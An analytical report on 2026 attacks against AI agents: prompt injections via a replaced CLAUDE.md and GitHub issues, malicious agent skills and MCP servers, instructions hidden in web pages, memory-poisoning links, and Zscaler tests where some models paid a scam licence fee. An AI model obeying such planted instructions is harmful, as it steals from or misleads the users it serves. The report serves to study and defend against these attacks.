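Sharma's report gives three different success counts for the seven targets: at least four, five, and at least six. The differences seem to come from how it treats the Microsoft and RustPython cases. Cohen counted three confirmed cases on 3 March, and Datadog's later account confirms a fourth.

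The claim that hackerbot-claw succeeded against more than half its targets is therefore correct for Sharma's seven, even counting only the four confirmed successes. Adding datadog-agent, which Sharma left out, lowers the confirmed rate to half. Neither figure measures how vulnerable GitHub projects are in general, because the attacker chose projects that seemed to have flaws.

Datadog's rules prevented hackerbot-claw from changing the main code or approving its own changes, and no important secrets were within its reach. The harm to Trivy was far greater, though hackerbot-claw was not its only intruder.

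Six of the eight attacks exploited ordinary workflow flaws and did not involve an AI system belonging to the victim. Like LameHug, they are examples of an attacker using AI. Only the attacks on ambient-code and datadog-agent were attempts at prompt injection.

### How the targeted AI agents responded

In the ambient-code project, Claude Code reviewed changes proposed by outsiders. On 28 February, hackerbot-claw proposed a change that replaced CLAUDE.md, the project's guidance for the model. The new text contained instructions for Claude to alter a public file, save the change to the project and post a comment approving the attacker's work. A second proposal contained similar instructions disguised as the project's normal review policy.

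The workflow loaded the attacker's version of CLAUDE.md as trusted guidance, so the model read it. According to Sharma, Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified both attempts, refused to follow the planted instructions and posted warnings to the maintainers. The evidence is unusually good because GitHub's job summary preserved the model's reasoning and tool use, and the second review quoted the instructions.

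Sharma writes that Claude's detection was "the only defense that held". But the workflow also restricted Claude's tools, and Sharma says elsewhere that Claude could not have changed files even if the attack had fooled it. Claude could still post comments, so its refusal probably prevented the false approval.

The project had made the attack easier by ignoring Anthropic's advice. Its settings allowed any GitHub user to start the review, and the workflow ran with permission to change the project's code. The software printed a security warning about this and then continued.

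Datadog's AI agent sorted new bug reports and sent them to the right team. On 27 February, the attacker, hackerbot-claw, opened two reports within 20 minutes. In one, it told the agent to label every open report. In the other, it told the agent to add hackerbot-claw to the file that lists who is responsible for the code. It also asked for a story about itself in both reports.

Hamsen and colleagues found replies in the workflow's output in which Claude recognised and refused both attempts. The attacker had evidently studied the workflow, because one message specifically told the agent to ignore several of its defensive instructions. Datadog concluded that a successful injection would not have exposed sensitive secrets or let the attacker insert code.

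In all four attempts, the model read the planted text but did not follow it. The Cline attack probably succeeded because its issue title made the harmful action look like routine preparation, whereas most of hackerbot-claw's instructions openly told the agent to abandon its task or do something unrelated to it.

Four refusals are too few to show that such agents are safe, because a model that followed a third of such instructions would still refuse four in a row about one time in five. Hamsen and colleagues cite Anthropic's own tests, in which an attacker given 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of succeeding at least once against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against the older Sonnet 4.5. An automated attacker can easily make many attempts, so Datadog also recommends limiting an agent's tools and keeping secrets out of its reach.

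### Who broke into Trivy

Trivy is a widely used program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Intruders attacked it in February and again in March 2026. Many accounts attribute both attacks to hackerbot-claw or link hackerbot-claw to TeamPCP, which carried out the March attack.

BoostSecurity Labs' *MegaGame10418* uncovered an earlier attack by a different GitHub account. The blogger Robert reproduces a timeline that Trivy's lead maintainer built from GitHub's internal logs. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) covers the later attack.

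| Date (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February, 00:18 | An account called MegaGame10418 attacks a Trivy workflow and probably steals an access token within ten minutes | BoostSecurity Labs |
| 27 February, 12:01 | Someone begins using the stolen token | Robert |
| 28 February, 03:28 | hackerbot-claw runs code in the same workflow | Sharma |
| 28 February, 03:47 | Someone uses the token to post a message from hackerbot-claw in the project | Sharma |
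| 1 March, 00:14 | An intruder starts deleting Trivy's past releases, then makes the project private and puts an empty one in its place | Robert and Sharma |
| 1 March | Trivy's team announces the break-in and replaces its credentials, but misses some | Aqua Security |
| 19 March, 17:43 | An attacker begins publishing malicious versions of Trivy and related tools | Aqua Security |

Someone was therefore using the token more than 15 hours before hackerbot-claw's attack on Trivy. The maintainer at first thought MegaGame10418 and hackerbot-claw were probably the same attacker because of matching signs, including the token's fingerprint. But the fingerprint would also match if two intruders had stolen the same token through the same flaw.

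Aqua later changed its view. According to ramimac, Aqua's final review found that hackerbot-claw's behaviour and the software it used to connect differed from those in the other events. This finding deserves more weight than the maintainer's early impression because it followed a longer investigation.

ramimac goes too far, however, in labelling the claim that hackerbot-claw compromised Trivy simply "false". Sharma's logs show its code running in Trivy's workflow. Proulx (2026), in *20 Days Later*, a later BoostSecurity article, adds that the stolen Trivy account created branches with the same unusual emoji name that hackerbot-claw used elsewhere. The most likely explanation is that hackerbot-claw did break in and obtain the token, but that someone else had already done so.

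It is less clear who published two tampered versions of Trivy's VS Code extension. GCVE's *MAL-2026-2230* (2026) says the extension tried to start various AI tools with a prompt telling them to gather sensitive information and publish it on GitHub. NVD's *CVE-2026-28353 Detail* describes code designed to steal data through a local coding agent. The Nx attack used the same method. Neither entry identifies an AI tool that followed the prompt or a user who lost data.

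Pillar Security attributes the extension to hackerbot-claw. But in Robert's timeline, someone used the stolen token in the extension's GitHub project on the afternoon of 27 February, more than 14 hours before hackerbot-claw first approached Trivy. The other intruder is at least as likely to be responsible.

### TeamPCP, Trivy and LiteLLM

StepSecurity described hackerbot-claw's theft of the token and wrote of the March attack that "the attacker struck again", which helped give the impression that the same attacker carried out both Trivy attacks. Aqua also connects the attacks, saying that the intruder kept access through credentials that Aqua's team had failed to replace, but it does not name hackerbot-claw as the intruder.

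Proulx leaves open how the attacker regained access in March. He first wrote that Trivy had never replaced the stolen token, then withdrew the claim after another researcher found signs that it had. Even if the March attacker did use access stolen in February, someone else may have stolen it, because criminals, including TeamPCP, trade in stolen credentials.

The evidence for TeamPCP's role in March is better. The malware contained the name "TeamPCP Cloud stealer", and its methods resembled the group's earlier work. Aqua acknowledges that the name could be a false clue but considers the attribution plausible. During the response, someone also posted taunts in TeamPCP's name.

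The March malware collected passwords and keys using ordinary code, then ran the real Trivy scan so users would see normal results. The malicious version of the main Trivy program was available for about three hours. The attackers also altered almost every version of trivy-action, a tool that runs Trivy in build workflows, and some of these stayed available until the next morning. More than 10,000 workflows refer to trivy-action, according to Proulx, though not all of them would have run it during the attack.

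LiteLLM, a tool that lets programs use language models from different companies, is on ramimac's list of TeamPCP's victims but is not among the eight projects that BoostSecurity Labs lists as hackerbot-claw's targets. The first-hand reports therefore support treating hackerbot-claw and TeamPCP as separate attackers that both reached Trivy, and give no reason to blame hackerbot-claw for the LiteLLM compromise.

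The damage from TeamPCP's thefts continued after the malicious packages were gone. Wiz found, according to ramimac's summary, that the group tested stolen keys, explored victims' cloud accounts within 24 hours and then copied code and databases in bulk. In one case Kudelski Security investigated, intruders used stolen AWS keys to search all 29 of Amazon's cloud regions. They could also have read five private keys the victim had stored unencrypted.

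## Malicious skills and connectors for AI agents

The SANDWORM_MODE malware secretly installed its own MCP server on the computers it infected. Other attackers publish a malicious add-on in a public marketplace and wait for people to install it. Since September 2025, researchers have found hundreds of malicious skills and an MCP server that copied its users' email to an outsider. Few of these add-ons clearly depended on manipulating a model.

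### Who may publish, and what an add-on can do

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent loads a skill's written instructions when a user's request matches the skill's description. The agent then follows those instructions and runs any code they call for, so an attacker can put the harmful step in the code, the instructions or both.

Installing a skill typically gives it all the user's privileges on the computer, with little checking, according to *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). An MCP server can be just as sensitive, since one that sends email for an assistant handles every message the assistant sends through it.

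ClawHub is the official skill registry for OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on developers' computers. In early February 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese antivirus company Antiy. Two other registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, mainly list skills from public GitHub projects. Liu and colleagues found that neither registry vetted these skills.

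### The connector that copied email

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In 2025 an independent developer published an npm package called postmark-mcp that let AI assistants send messages through Postmark. The code came from Postmark's own project, which the company had not yet put on npm.

The first fifteen versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing message to an address on the developer's website. Koi reported it as the first malicious MCP server found in the wild. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates that report to 25 September.

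OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), which credits Google's open-source security team, describes the same behaviour. The entry appeared a day after Koi's report, so it may not be fully independent. According to The Stack, Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package". The developer gave Koi no explanation but deleted the package from npm, which did not remove copies already installed.

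Koi documents about 1,500 downloads a week. The malicious version had been out for eight days when Koi published its post, so at that rate it had been downloaded roughly 1,700 times. Koi assumed that 20% of a week's downloads were in active use and that each belonged to a separate organisation, which gave an estimate of 300 organisations sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It admitted that it was guessing, but elsewhere in the same post it described all 1,500 weekly downloads as compromised. Nobody has publicly identified a victim. Postmark told users to check their email logs, where the extra recipient should appear.

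To carry out the theft, the developer deceived the people who installed the tool but did not need to deceive the AI. The assistant called the tool to send a message, as its user wanted, and ordinary code in the tool added the extra recipient.

### ClawHavoc

On 1 February 2026, Koi (2026) published an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi found 341 malicious skills and attributed 335 of them to a single operation, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi wrote the report in the voice of its own OpenClaw bot but says a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated every finding.

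The ClawHavoc skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube utilities. Their instructions listed another program as a requirement. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which antivirus scanners could not look inside. Mac users got a command to paste into the Terminal, which installed Atomic Stealer. Criminals rent this malware for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets.

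Of the other six skills, three also required a fake program, two hid a backdoor in working code, and one sent the bot's stored credentials to an outside address. The first three fetched their Mac malware from the same server as ClawHavoc, so they may belong to the same operation.

### Why the counts differ

Other companies soon published their own figures for ClawHub. OpenSourceMalware sorted the skills it found by the program they delivered. Guo and colleagues cite a count by Snyk, *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites one by Cisco, and Unit 42 cites one by Bitdefender.

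| Who counted | Result | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, 1 February | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | Malicious skills on the registry |
| OpenSourceMalware | 353 | Skills delivering either of two fake programs |
| Antiy, 5 February | 1,184 | Malicious packages in the registry's history, including removed ones |
| Koi, 16 February | 824 of more than 10,700 (under 8%) | Malicious skills found as the registry grew |
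| Snyk, in Guo and colleagues | 76 of 3,984 (2%) | "Confirmed malicious payloads" |
| Cisco, in *SKILLLITE* | Over 800 (about 20%) | Malicious skills planted on the registry |
| Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | About 17% | Skills with malicious payloads in the first weeks |

These figures do not show the growth of one campaign. Antiy's total is the highest, but it is eleven days older than Koi's 824. Antiy included packages that ClawHub had already removed, and two accounts had uploaded 90% of them. Koi's count more than doubled in two weeks, but the malicious share of the registry fell because the registry had grown almost fourfold.

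Cisco's 20% implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, so it probably combines a count and a registry size from different dates. Snyk's figure may be much lower because it counted each payload once, however many skills carried it, in which case its 76 payloads could account for hundreds of skills.

The share of skills that a study flags depends heavily on its definition. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier scan that flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky. In their own study of 98,380 skills, collected from skills.rest and skillsmp.com in January 2026, they confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious. They searched the skills for suspicious patterns, ran the 4,287 matches on isolated systems with fake credentials, and had two researchers review any that misbehaved.

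Even that figure depends on what counts as malicious. Liu and colleagues checked a sample of the matches they had not confirmed. Of these, 1.9% contained attacks they had missed, and 93.2% contained dormant triggers that had not fired during the one-minute test. Counting only the missed attacks would add about 80 skills to the total, while counting every dormant trigger as malicious would raise it to about 4,000.

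A larger scan, which Paubox reports second-hand, covered almost 900,000 skills and labelled more than 25,000 suspicious but only about 3,000 malicious. Paubox emphasises that the malicious total rose fivefold between March and May 2026, but the number of skills scanned rose fifteenfold, so the malicious share fell from about 1% to 0.3%.

### Whom the skills tried to fool

In Koi's first audit, 338 of the 341 malicious skills had instructions to install a fake program, and the other three contained ordinary malicious code. Koi did not describe any skill that relied only on manipulating the agent.

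Guo and colleagues later collected 703 real malicious skills from ClawHub, 81% of them from two accounts. Of these, 607 (86%) required a fake program and 12 (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or rules. Most of the remaining 84 or so (12%) contained conventional malware. The 1.7% may be slightly too high, because one example adds a start-up command to Claude Code's settings that runs whether or not a model follows it.

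Instructions to the agent were more common in the registries that Liu and colleagues studied. Sixteen of their 157 skills (10%) tried to override the agent's rules without downloading outside code, and another eight tried to override the rules and also downloaded code. One publisher produced 85 near-identical skills imitating well-known brands. Without those, the share relying mainly on instructions would be about a fifth. One email skill told the agent to blind-copy an outsider without telling the user, as postmark-mcp had done using code.

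*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that hid a harmful payload behind an innocent purpose. Most stole credentials or installed malware, and prompt injection was one of several less common attacks.

On this evidence, about 2% of malicious skills on ClawHub clearly exploited the model, compared with 10% to 15% on the other two registries. The main uncertainty is who installed the fake programs. Antiy says the instructions tricked people into copying commands, and the instruction to paste text into the Terminal suggests a human reader. Guo and colleagues say the skills got the agent to install the program. Both are possible, because the agent reads the same file as the user. If agents often installed the programs themselves, most of the malicious ClawHub skills exploited a model, but no published log from a victim shows which happened.

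Guo and colleagues had an AI model write thousands of malicious skills and tested them with a real coding agent. They report that 75.8% of the prompt injections worked, compared with 94.5% of the code-based attacks. But they counted an injection as working even if the agent recognised and refused it, so the 75.8% figure does not measure how often agents obey injected instructions.

### Skills written for the agent

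A campaign in July 2026 aimed its instructions directly at agents. Zenity's *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an attacker who copied the GitHub project of Paperclip, an AI tool, under a similar name. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh, a registry run by the software company Vercel. They were harmless when listed on 5 July. The attacker changed them on 11 July, after they had gained installs and a reputation.

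The new version contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program that stole credentials. The attacker put these instructions in a separate setup guide and referred the agent to it from the main skill file, which still looked legitimate. Zenity ran the skills in a test environment and saw the program arrive and collect credentials. This is good evidence that an agent would follow the instructions, though it does not come from a victim's computer.

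The same attacker put two malicious packages on PyPI. Researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills remained available for three weeks.

An agent has difficulty resisting a malicious skill because users install skills for the agent to follow. The usual defence against indirect prompt injection, distrusting outside text, would make every skill useless. The agent has to judge whether each step serves the user's task, and installation steps often do serve it.

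Unit 42 found two ClawHub skills that used agents to make money without installing malware. Money-radar offered advice on banks and brokers, but its instructions had the agent recommend products through the publisher's referral links, which the publisher could change at any time. Letssendit had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet before the launch of a new token. Unit 42 did not report how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

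### Downloads and victims

Antiy counted 14,285 downloads of 60 packages from one account, and OpenSourceMalware reported almost 7,000 downloads for another account. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception* reports more than 5,000 downloads of a single skill, omnicogg, in under three weeks. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* reports nearly 100 installations of a skill that posed as ClawHub's official tool.

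ClawHub's download counter was easy to manipulate. The researcher Jamieson O'Reilly told The Stack that he had been able to inflate the count for his own test skill to more than 4,000 because the site did not check for repeated downloads. In March 2026, researchers at the security company Silverfort found a function that let anyone raise a skill's count without limit. Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* says that they used it to push their own email and calendar skill to the top of its category.

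The skill then ran about 3,900 times over six days for real users in more than 50 cities, each time sending Silverfort the user's name and network domain. When Silverfort asked its own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for managing email, the agent picked this one because it had the highest score. The 3,900 figure is more reliable than a download count, but it counts runs rather than people. Because the users had not agreed to take part, the experiment went beyond a proof of concept, though the code did little harm.

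The largest figure, more than 1.7 million installs of the Paperclip skills, is the least informative because skills.sh counts repeat installs by the same user and Zenity added together the counts for several skills that referred to one another. Zenity says it does not know how many victims there were. Neither Koi nor Unit 42 identifies anyone who lost money or credentials to a ClawHub skill, but this is weak evidence that nobody did, since people whose passwords are stolen may never learn which program took them.

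### What the registries did

ClawHub's operators removed many skills by hand in early February and added a reporting feature that hides a skill after three users report it. They then began screening skills with VirusTotal and a code scanner called ClawScan, and on 1 June announced that NVIDIA would help. They took at most a day to fix the flaw that Silverfort reported. Vercel and GitHub removed the Paperclip skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The registries that Liu and colleagues contacted eventually removed or delisted all 157 skills the team had identified.

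Between February and May, Unit 42 found five malicious skills that ClawHub's automated screening had not blocked, including money-radar and letssendit. Two others, aimed at users of the trading site TradingView, used almost the same fake-program trick as ClawHavoc, and the automated check had passed one of them. The publisher of the fifth, omnicogg, had added 22 megabytes of filler so that scanners would skip the file. JFrog had exposed omnicogg in March, but people could still download it in mid-May. OpenClaw deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them.

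Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its five finds can't be used to calculate a failure rate. Unit 42 is also not independent of Koi, because its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, now sells Koi's product.

Guo and colleagues provide a better measure of the screening. VirusTotal caught 88% of their 703 real malicious skills, most of which delivered recognisable malware, but only three of the 33 that stole credentials directly. It caught 22% of the full collection, which also includes skills they generated. The best scanner they tested, from the software company Sentry, caught 98% but also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular, apparently harmless skills, almost a quarter.

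## Instructions planted in web pages for AI assistants

An instruction on a web page can reach any AI assistant that reads the page while searching or browsing, even if the user never sees the instruction, whereas a malicious skill affects only people who install it. Companies and academics have searched for instructions planted in web pages and found thousands. Most were jokes, protests against AI or self-promotion, and scammers wrote a few. The evidence that assistants obey these instructions comes from tests.

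### Kaspersky's search in 2024

In August 2024 the security company Kaspersky published *What is prompt injection?* on Securelist. It had searched the open web, its own collection of scam pages and its email database for stock phrases used to make a model ignore its earlier instructions. It found just under a thousand pages with such wording, only some of which contained real injections. Kaspersky sorted those into four groups: praise for job applicants, advertising, protests against AI, and taunts aimed at suspected bots on social media.

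Kaspersky found no spam email or scam page that used planted instructions for a malicious purpose. It treated one instruction to delete every file on the computer as a joke, because it considered a model with both internet access and full control of a computer too far-fetched. Coding agents now often have internet access and permission to run commands, so the same instruction is more dangerous than it was in 2024, even if its author was joking.

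### Four searches in 2026

Four more searches appeared in March and April 2026. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, used the company's own monitoring data. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described examples that the security company Forcepoint found on live websites by looking for four stock phrases. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for 3,963 phrases.

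| Search | Material | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Securelist, August 2024 | Search engines, and Kaspersky's scam pages and emails | Just under 1,000 pages with the wording, no malicious use |
| Palo Alto Networks, March 2026 | Its own monitoring data | 12 cases and some percentages, no total |
| Google, April 2026 | Archives of 2 to 3 billion pages a month | Six categories and a 32% rise in malicious cases, no total |
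| Sewani, April 2026 | Live websites, number not stated | Ten examples |
| Khodayari and colleagues, April 2026 | 1.2 billion page addresses from one archive | 12,075 instances on 9,676 pages |

Only Khodayari and colleagues give both a count of planted instructions and the number of pages searched. They found such text on about one page in 124,000, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites). An assistant that read 100 random pages a day would encounter it about once every three and a half years. Assistants don't choose pages at random, though, and the text was less common on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones. Across millions of users, such encounters must still happen daily.

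The study's headline figure is higher, at 15,387 instances, and includes text from Censys and Shodan, two services that catalogue computers connected to the internet. The researchers searched those services for specific phrases, so the extra instances can't be used to estimate how common the text is. In the abstract, they nevertheless present the whole total as the result of analysing 1.2 billion addresses.

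Page counts also exaggerate how many people are planting instructions. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instances. One template appeared on 1,463 pages across two sites, and another on 359 pages of a single site. The second template closely resembles one of Sewani's ten examples.

All these searches have to separate real injections from text about injections, because tutorials and security articles use the same phrases. Khodayari and colleagues rejected 57% of their matches in Common Crawl. Google had its Gemini model classify the matches before people reviewed them. The boundary is still unclear. Palo Alto Networks' report, for example, is an article about injections, but it opens with an instruction to AI agents not to follow the commands it discusses.

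The searches also miss a lot. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login. Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound because their phrases would not catch most disguised or non-English text, and because a site could show an instruction only to particular AI agents.

The studies disagree about how often authors hide the text. Khodayari and colleagues class 87% of instances as invisible, while Palo Alto Networks found that visible text was the most common method, at 38%. Part of the difference comes from where they looked. About half of the instances in Khodayari and colleagues' study were in headers, technical messages that a server sends with a page but browsers don't display.

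The definitions of hidden text also differ. Khodayari and colleagues count text as hidden if it has low contrast with its background or lies outside the visible part of the window, so pale grey text or a footer that readers have to scroll to might qualify. Palo Alto Networks, however, classes two instructions in page footers as visible. The 87% is therefore a poor measure of how many authors were trying to deceive human readers.

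### What the authors wanted

Khodayari and colleagues sorted their 15,387 instances by apparent aim, giving some of them more than one label:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt an AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work.
- 3,096 tried to expose AI visitors, for example by asking for a telltale word.
- 2,632 told the model to abandon its task for no clear purpose.
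- 1,521 sought praise, citations or customers.
- 13 asked for secrets or for the AI system's own instructions.

The first group is less alarming than it sounds, since the most common template in the whole study is a request for random numbers. Google found many harmless pranks. One, described in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, tells assistants to tweet like a bird. Several of Sewani's ten examples are similar. One tells assistants to write a poem about corn, another tells them to put the word "cows" in every summary, and a third has the label "AI funnies". Sewani classifies these as denial of service or as poisoning of the model's output.

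Instructions protesting against scraping, the automated copying of websites, are also common. In 2024 Kaspersky found a Brazilian artist's page that forbade AI systems to use its contents and told them to garble their answers. Google found a page that lured AI systems to a second page that never finished loading. Site owners may regard this as self-defence, but people who ask an assistant to summarise the page still get a useless summary.

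Businesses plant text to win customers. Palo Alto Networks describes a hidden request for glowing reviews of a spa in Costa Rica, and a scam site whose text recommends it as the official site of a well-known betting company. Google saw more elaborate promotional text that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. A few people use their personal sites to praise themselves to AI recruiters, much as job applicants do in résumés.

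Attempts to take money are rarer. Palo Alto Networks and Sewani describe the same site, which instructs assistants to send $5,000 to a PayPal account. Sewani argues that the exact amount and detailed steps show that whoever wrote them wanted immediate payment, though someone could also have written them as a joke. Other pages in Palo Alto Networks' report instruct an assistant to buy running shoes, take out a subscription or make a donation.

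A web page that tells an AI assistant to delete files or databases has become the standard example of a dangerous page. In Palo Alto Networks' data, 14.2% of the instructions were meant to destroy data, while Khodayari and colleagues found 157 instances of harmful commands, about 1% of their total. The difference may mean little, because Palo Alto Networks gives no total and its sample may be small. The three shares it published for the instructions' intended purposes, 28.6%, 14.2% and 9.5%, are close to six, three and two cases out of 21.

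Attempts to steal data are the rarest. Google found a small number and judged the example it published to be a website author's experiment. Sewani's example includes a request for a secret key, but it also mentions a "flag", the usual name for the hidden text players look for in hacking competitions, so the page may have been part of a puzzle.

Google concluded that most of the destructive and data-stealing text came from individuals running experiments or pranks, who had not adopted the advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Palo Alto Networks and Sewani write that attackers are "actively" weaponising the technique. Palo Alto Networks rates severity by the action requested, so a one-line comment telling an AI agent to delete its database counts as "critical" even if no agent could or would do it. Google's conclusion fits the published examples better.

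Sewani also suggests that similar wording on different sites is a sign of "organized tooling". But Kaspersky had found that the best-known phrase was already a popular meme in 2024, so many people may simply have copied it. Help Net Security compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

### What a 32% rise means

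Google repeated its scan on several monthly archives and found that malicious cases rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It did not publish the number of cases in either month, so readers cannot judge whether the rise was due to chance. Chance could easily explain a 32% rise from 25 cases to 33, but it would be a poor explanation for one from 2,500 to 3,300 if the cases were independent.

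The instances Google counted may not be independent, because one person can add the same text to every page of a site. A single new site like the one with 359 affected pages could produce a large increase. Google doesn't say whether it counted pages, sites or separate instructions.

The archives also vary in size. If one month's archive held 2 billion pages and a later one held 3 billion, the number of cases would rise by half even if the web hadn't changed. Google doesn't mention adjusting for this. Two months are too few to establish a trend, especially since planted text can appear and disappear. When Khodayari and colleagues revisited pages in January 2026, three months after the archive date, they could not find about a third of the instructions that had been in the body of a page. Some sites may have removed the text, and others may have shown the researchers' automated browser a different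 page.

Other planted text lasts much longer. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages they had found, and 66% of those with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection. They did not look for pages that had once contained an injection and later lost it, so we can't tell from their data whether the total number of such pages is growing.

Scams are better evidence that the threat has grown. Kaspersky searched its collection of scam pages in 2024 and found none that used prompt injection maliciously. By July 2026, researchers had documented scam pages aimed at AI advertisement reviewers, search assistants and agents that can make payments. The numbers are still small, and the later researchers used different data from Kaspersky's.

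### Links that plant a recommendation

Some companies put the instruction in a link instead of in the page. Their websites offer a button for an AI summary, which opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled message. The message asks for the summary but also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. As in the Amazon Q and Nx attacks, the assistant receives the instruction as if the user had written it. Many assistants can save facts about a user for later conversations, so one click could affect the assistant's advice for months.

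Microsoft (2026) reported in February that it had found 50 such messages from 31 companies over 60 days, in links that appeared in email traffic. The companies were all real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. Freely available tools, including an npm package, generate the buttons and are advertised to website owners with the promise of a "presence in AI memory".

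This is firm evidence that identifiable businesses planted instructions, although Microsoft did not name them. The evidence that the instructions work is weaker. Microsoft illustrated the attack with an invented website, which appeared in the assistant's saved memories after a click. Microsoft wrote that the effects of the real messages varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases nobody could reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

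Microsoft gave other companies a search query for finding employees who had clicked such links, but it did not say how many people it had found. In its most striking example, which is hypothetical, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier on an assistant's biased advice. A real victim would have trouble noticing, because the advice might look reasonable and the victim might have clicked the link weeks earlier.

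Microsoft counted 31 companies and 50 messages, but OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, reports that over 50 companies were involved.

### The scam advertisement and its AI reviewer

Advertising platforms can use AI to check adverts before people see them. In December 2025 Palo Alto Networks found a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 attempts to get an AI reviewer to approve it. Its author hid them in many ways and labelled the methods in the code, apparently hoping that at least one would work.

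This is the clearest case in any of the surveys of planted text supporting a real scam. Palo Alto Networks says it knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack succeeded against a working advertisement checker, although its heading, "The First Real-World AI Ad Review Bypass", suggests that the scammer fooled one. The company does not name a platform that reviewed the page or report that any AI system read it.

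The page's existence doesn't show that it passed a check either, since anyone can publish a web page without an advertising platform's approval. Only a platform's own records could show that the page bypassed a check.

### What a page scan can show

A scan of web pages can prove that someone planted instructions, but not that an AI assistant read them, because it doesn't capture records of who visited. In its report on Google's study, AI News (2026) claimed that public web pages are "actively hijacking" companies' AI agents, which goes well beyond the evidence. Google had found text designed to manipulate an assistant, but did not identify any assistant that had obeyed it. Sewani makes a similarly unsupported claim that "a real-world action executes" in all ten cases, without providing a log or identifying a victim for any of them.

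An assistant that visits a page may not receive the instruction planted there. Some products give the model only the words on the page, which leaves out anything in a header or in a comment in the code, while others pass on the page's full code.

Website owners may have better evidence of whether AI systems obey planted instructions than researchers who scan the pages. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 instances, on 18 hosts, of instructions that act as traps by telling an AI system to contact another address or do something else that reveals its presence. If nothing else leads to that address, each request to it is a sign that an AI system read the instruction and obeyed. The owners' records could give the first estimate of how often this happens on the live web, but the study did not collect them.

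### Tests with the planted text

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models would follow the planted instructions they had found. They took 100 different instructions with the pages that contained them, gave each page to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 8%, when small models received a page as plain text. Commercial models such as OpenAI's GPT followed the instruction in five of 800 runs.

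Plain text was riskier because it removed the signs that an instruction had been hidden. The models followed only 0.2% of instructions when they received the server's complete response, including headers. But they failed to produce a usable answer in about a quarter of those runs, often because the input was too long, which partly explains the low rate. The plain-text rate could also be too low, because converting pages to plain text would have removed some of the instructions before the models saw them.

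In six runs, the model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it. The test covered only summaries, so none of these runs could have led to a payment or a deleted file.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the network security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes a site posing as documentation for a piece of Python software. Hidden text on the site told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence to fix an error, and gave them a way to pay by card or in cryptocurrency. Zscaler tested the attack by building an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and running it with 26 models. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

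Four in 26 is about 15%, roughly ten times the rate in the academic study. The tests differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the wording of the instructions probably matters. Almost all of the instructions that Khodayari and colleagues collected openly tell the model to drop its task. The scam page presents the purchase as a step in the task, and the issue title in the Cline attack presented installing a package in the same way.

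Zscaler also tested a fake site for DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden instructions for models to treat it as the official one. No model accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the real site. GPT-5.4 accepted it when it appeared among other sources without the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source.

The payments took place in Zscaler's own isolated tests, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports, and no real money was at risk. Zscaler nonetheless describes the results as "measurable real-world impact". The scam pages were real, and the tests show that they could fool some current agents.

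### Whether an assistant has lost money or data

None of these studies documents a deployed assistant that lost its user's money or data because of text on a web page. The most suggestive evidence is that the cryptocurrency account named on the fake documentation site had received payments, but these were larger than the site asked for, and Zscaler thought they might have come from earlier attacks. The site also showed human visitors the same payment options, so even a payment of the right size would not prove that an AI agent had sent it.

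OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) reports that the two campaigns Zscaler described caused financial losses, and it classifies the harm as "realized, not just potential". Zscaler reported no such losses. The OECD entry is another AI-generated one and seems to misreport the test payments as thefts.

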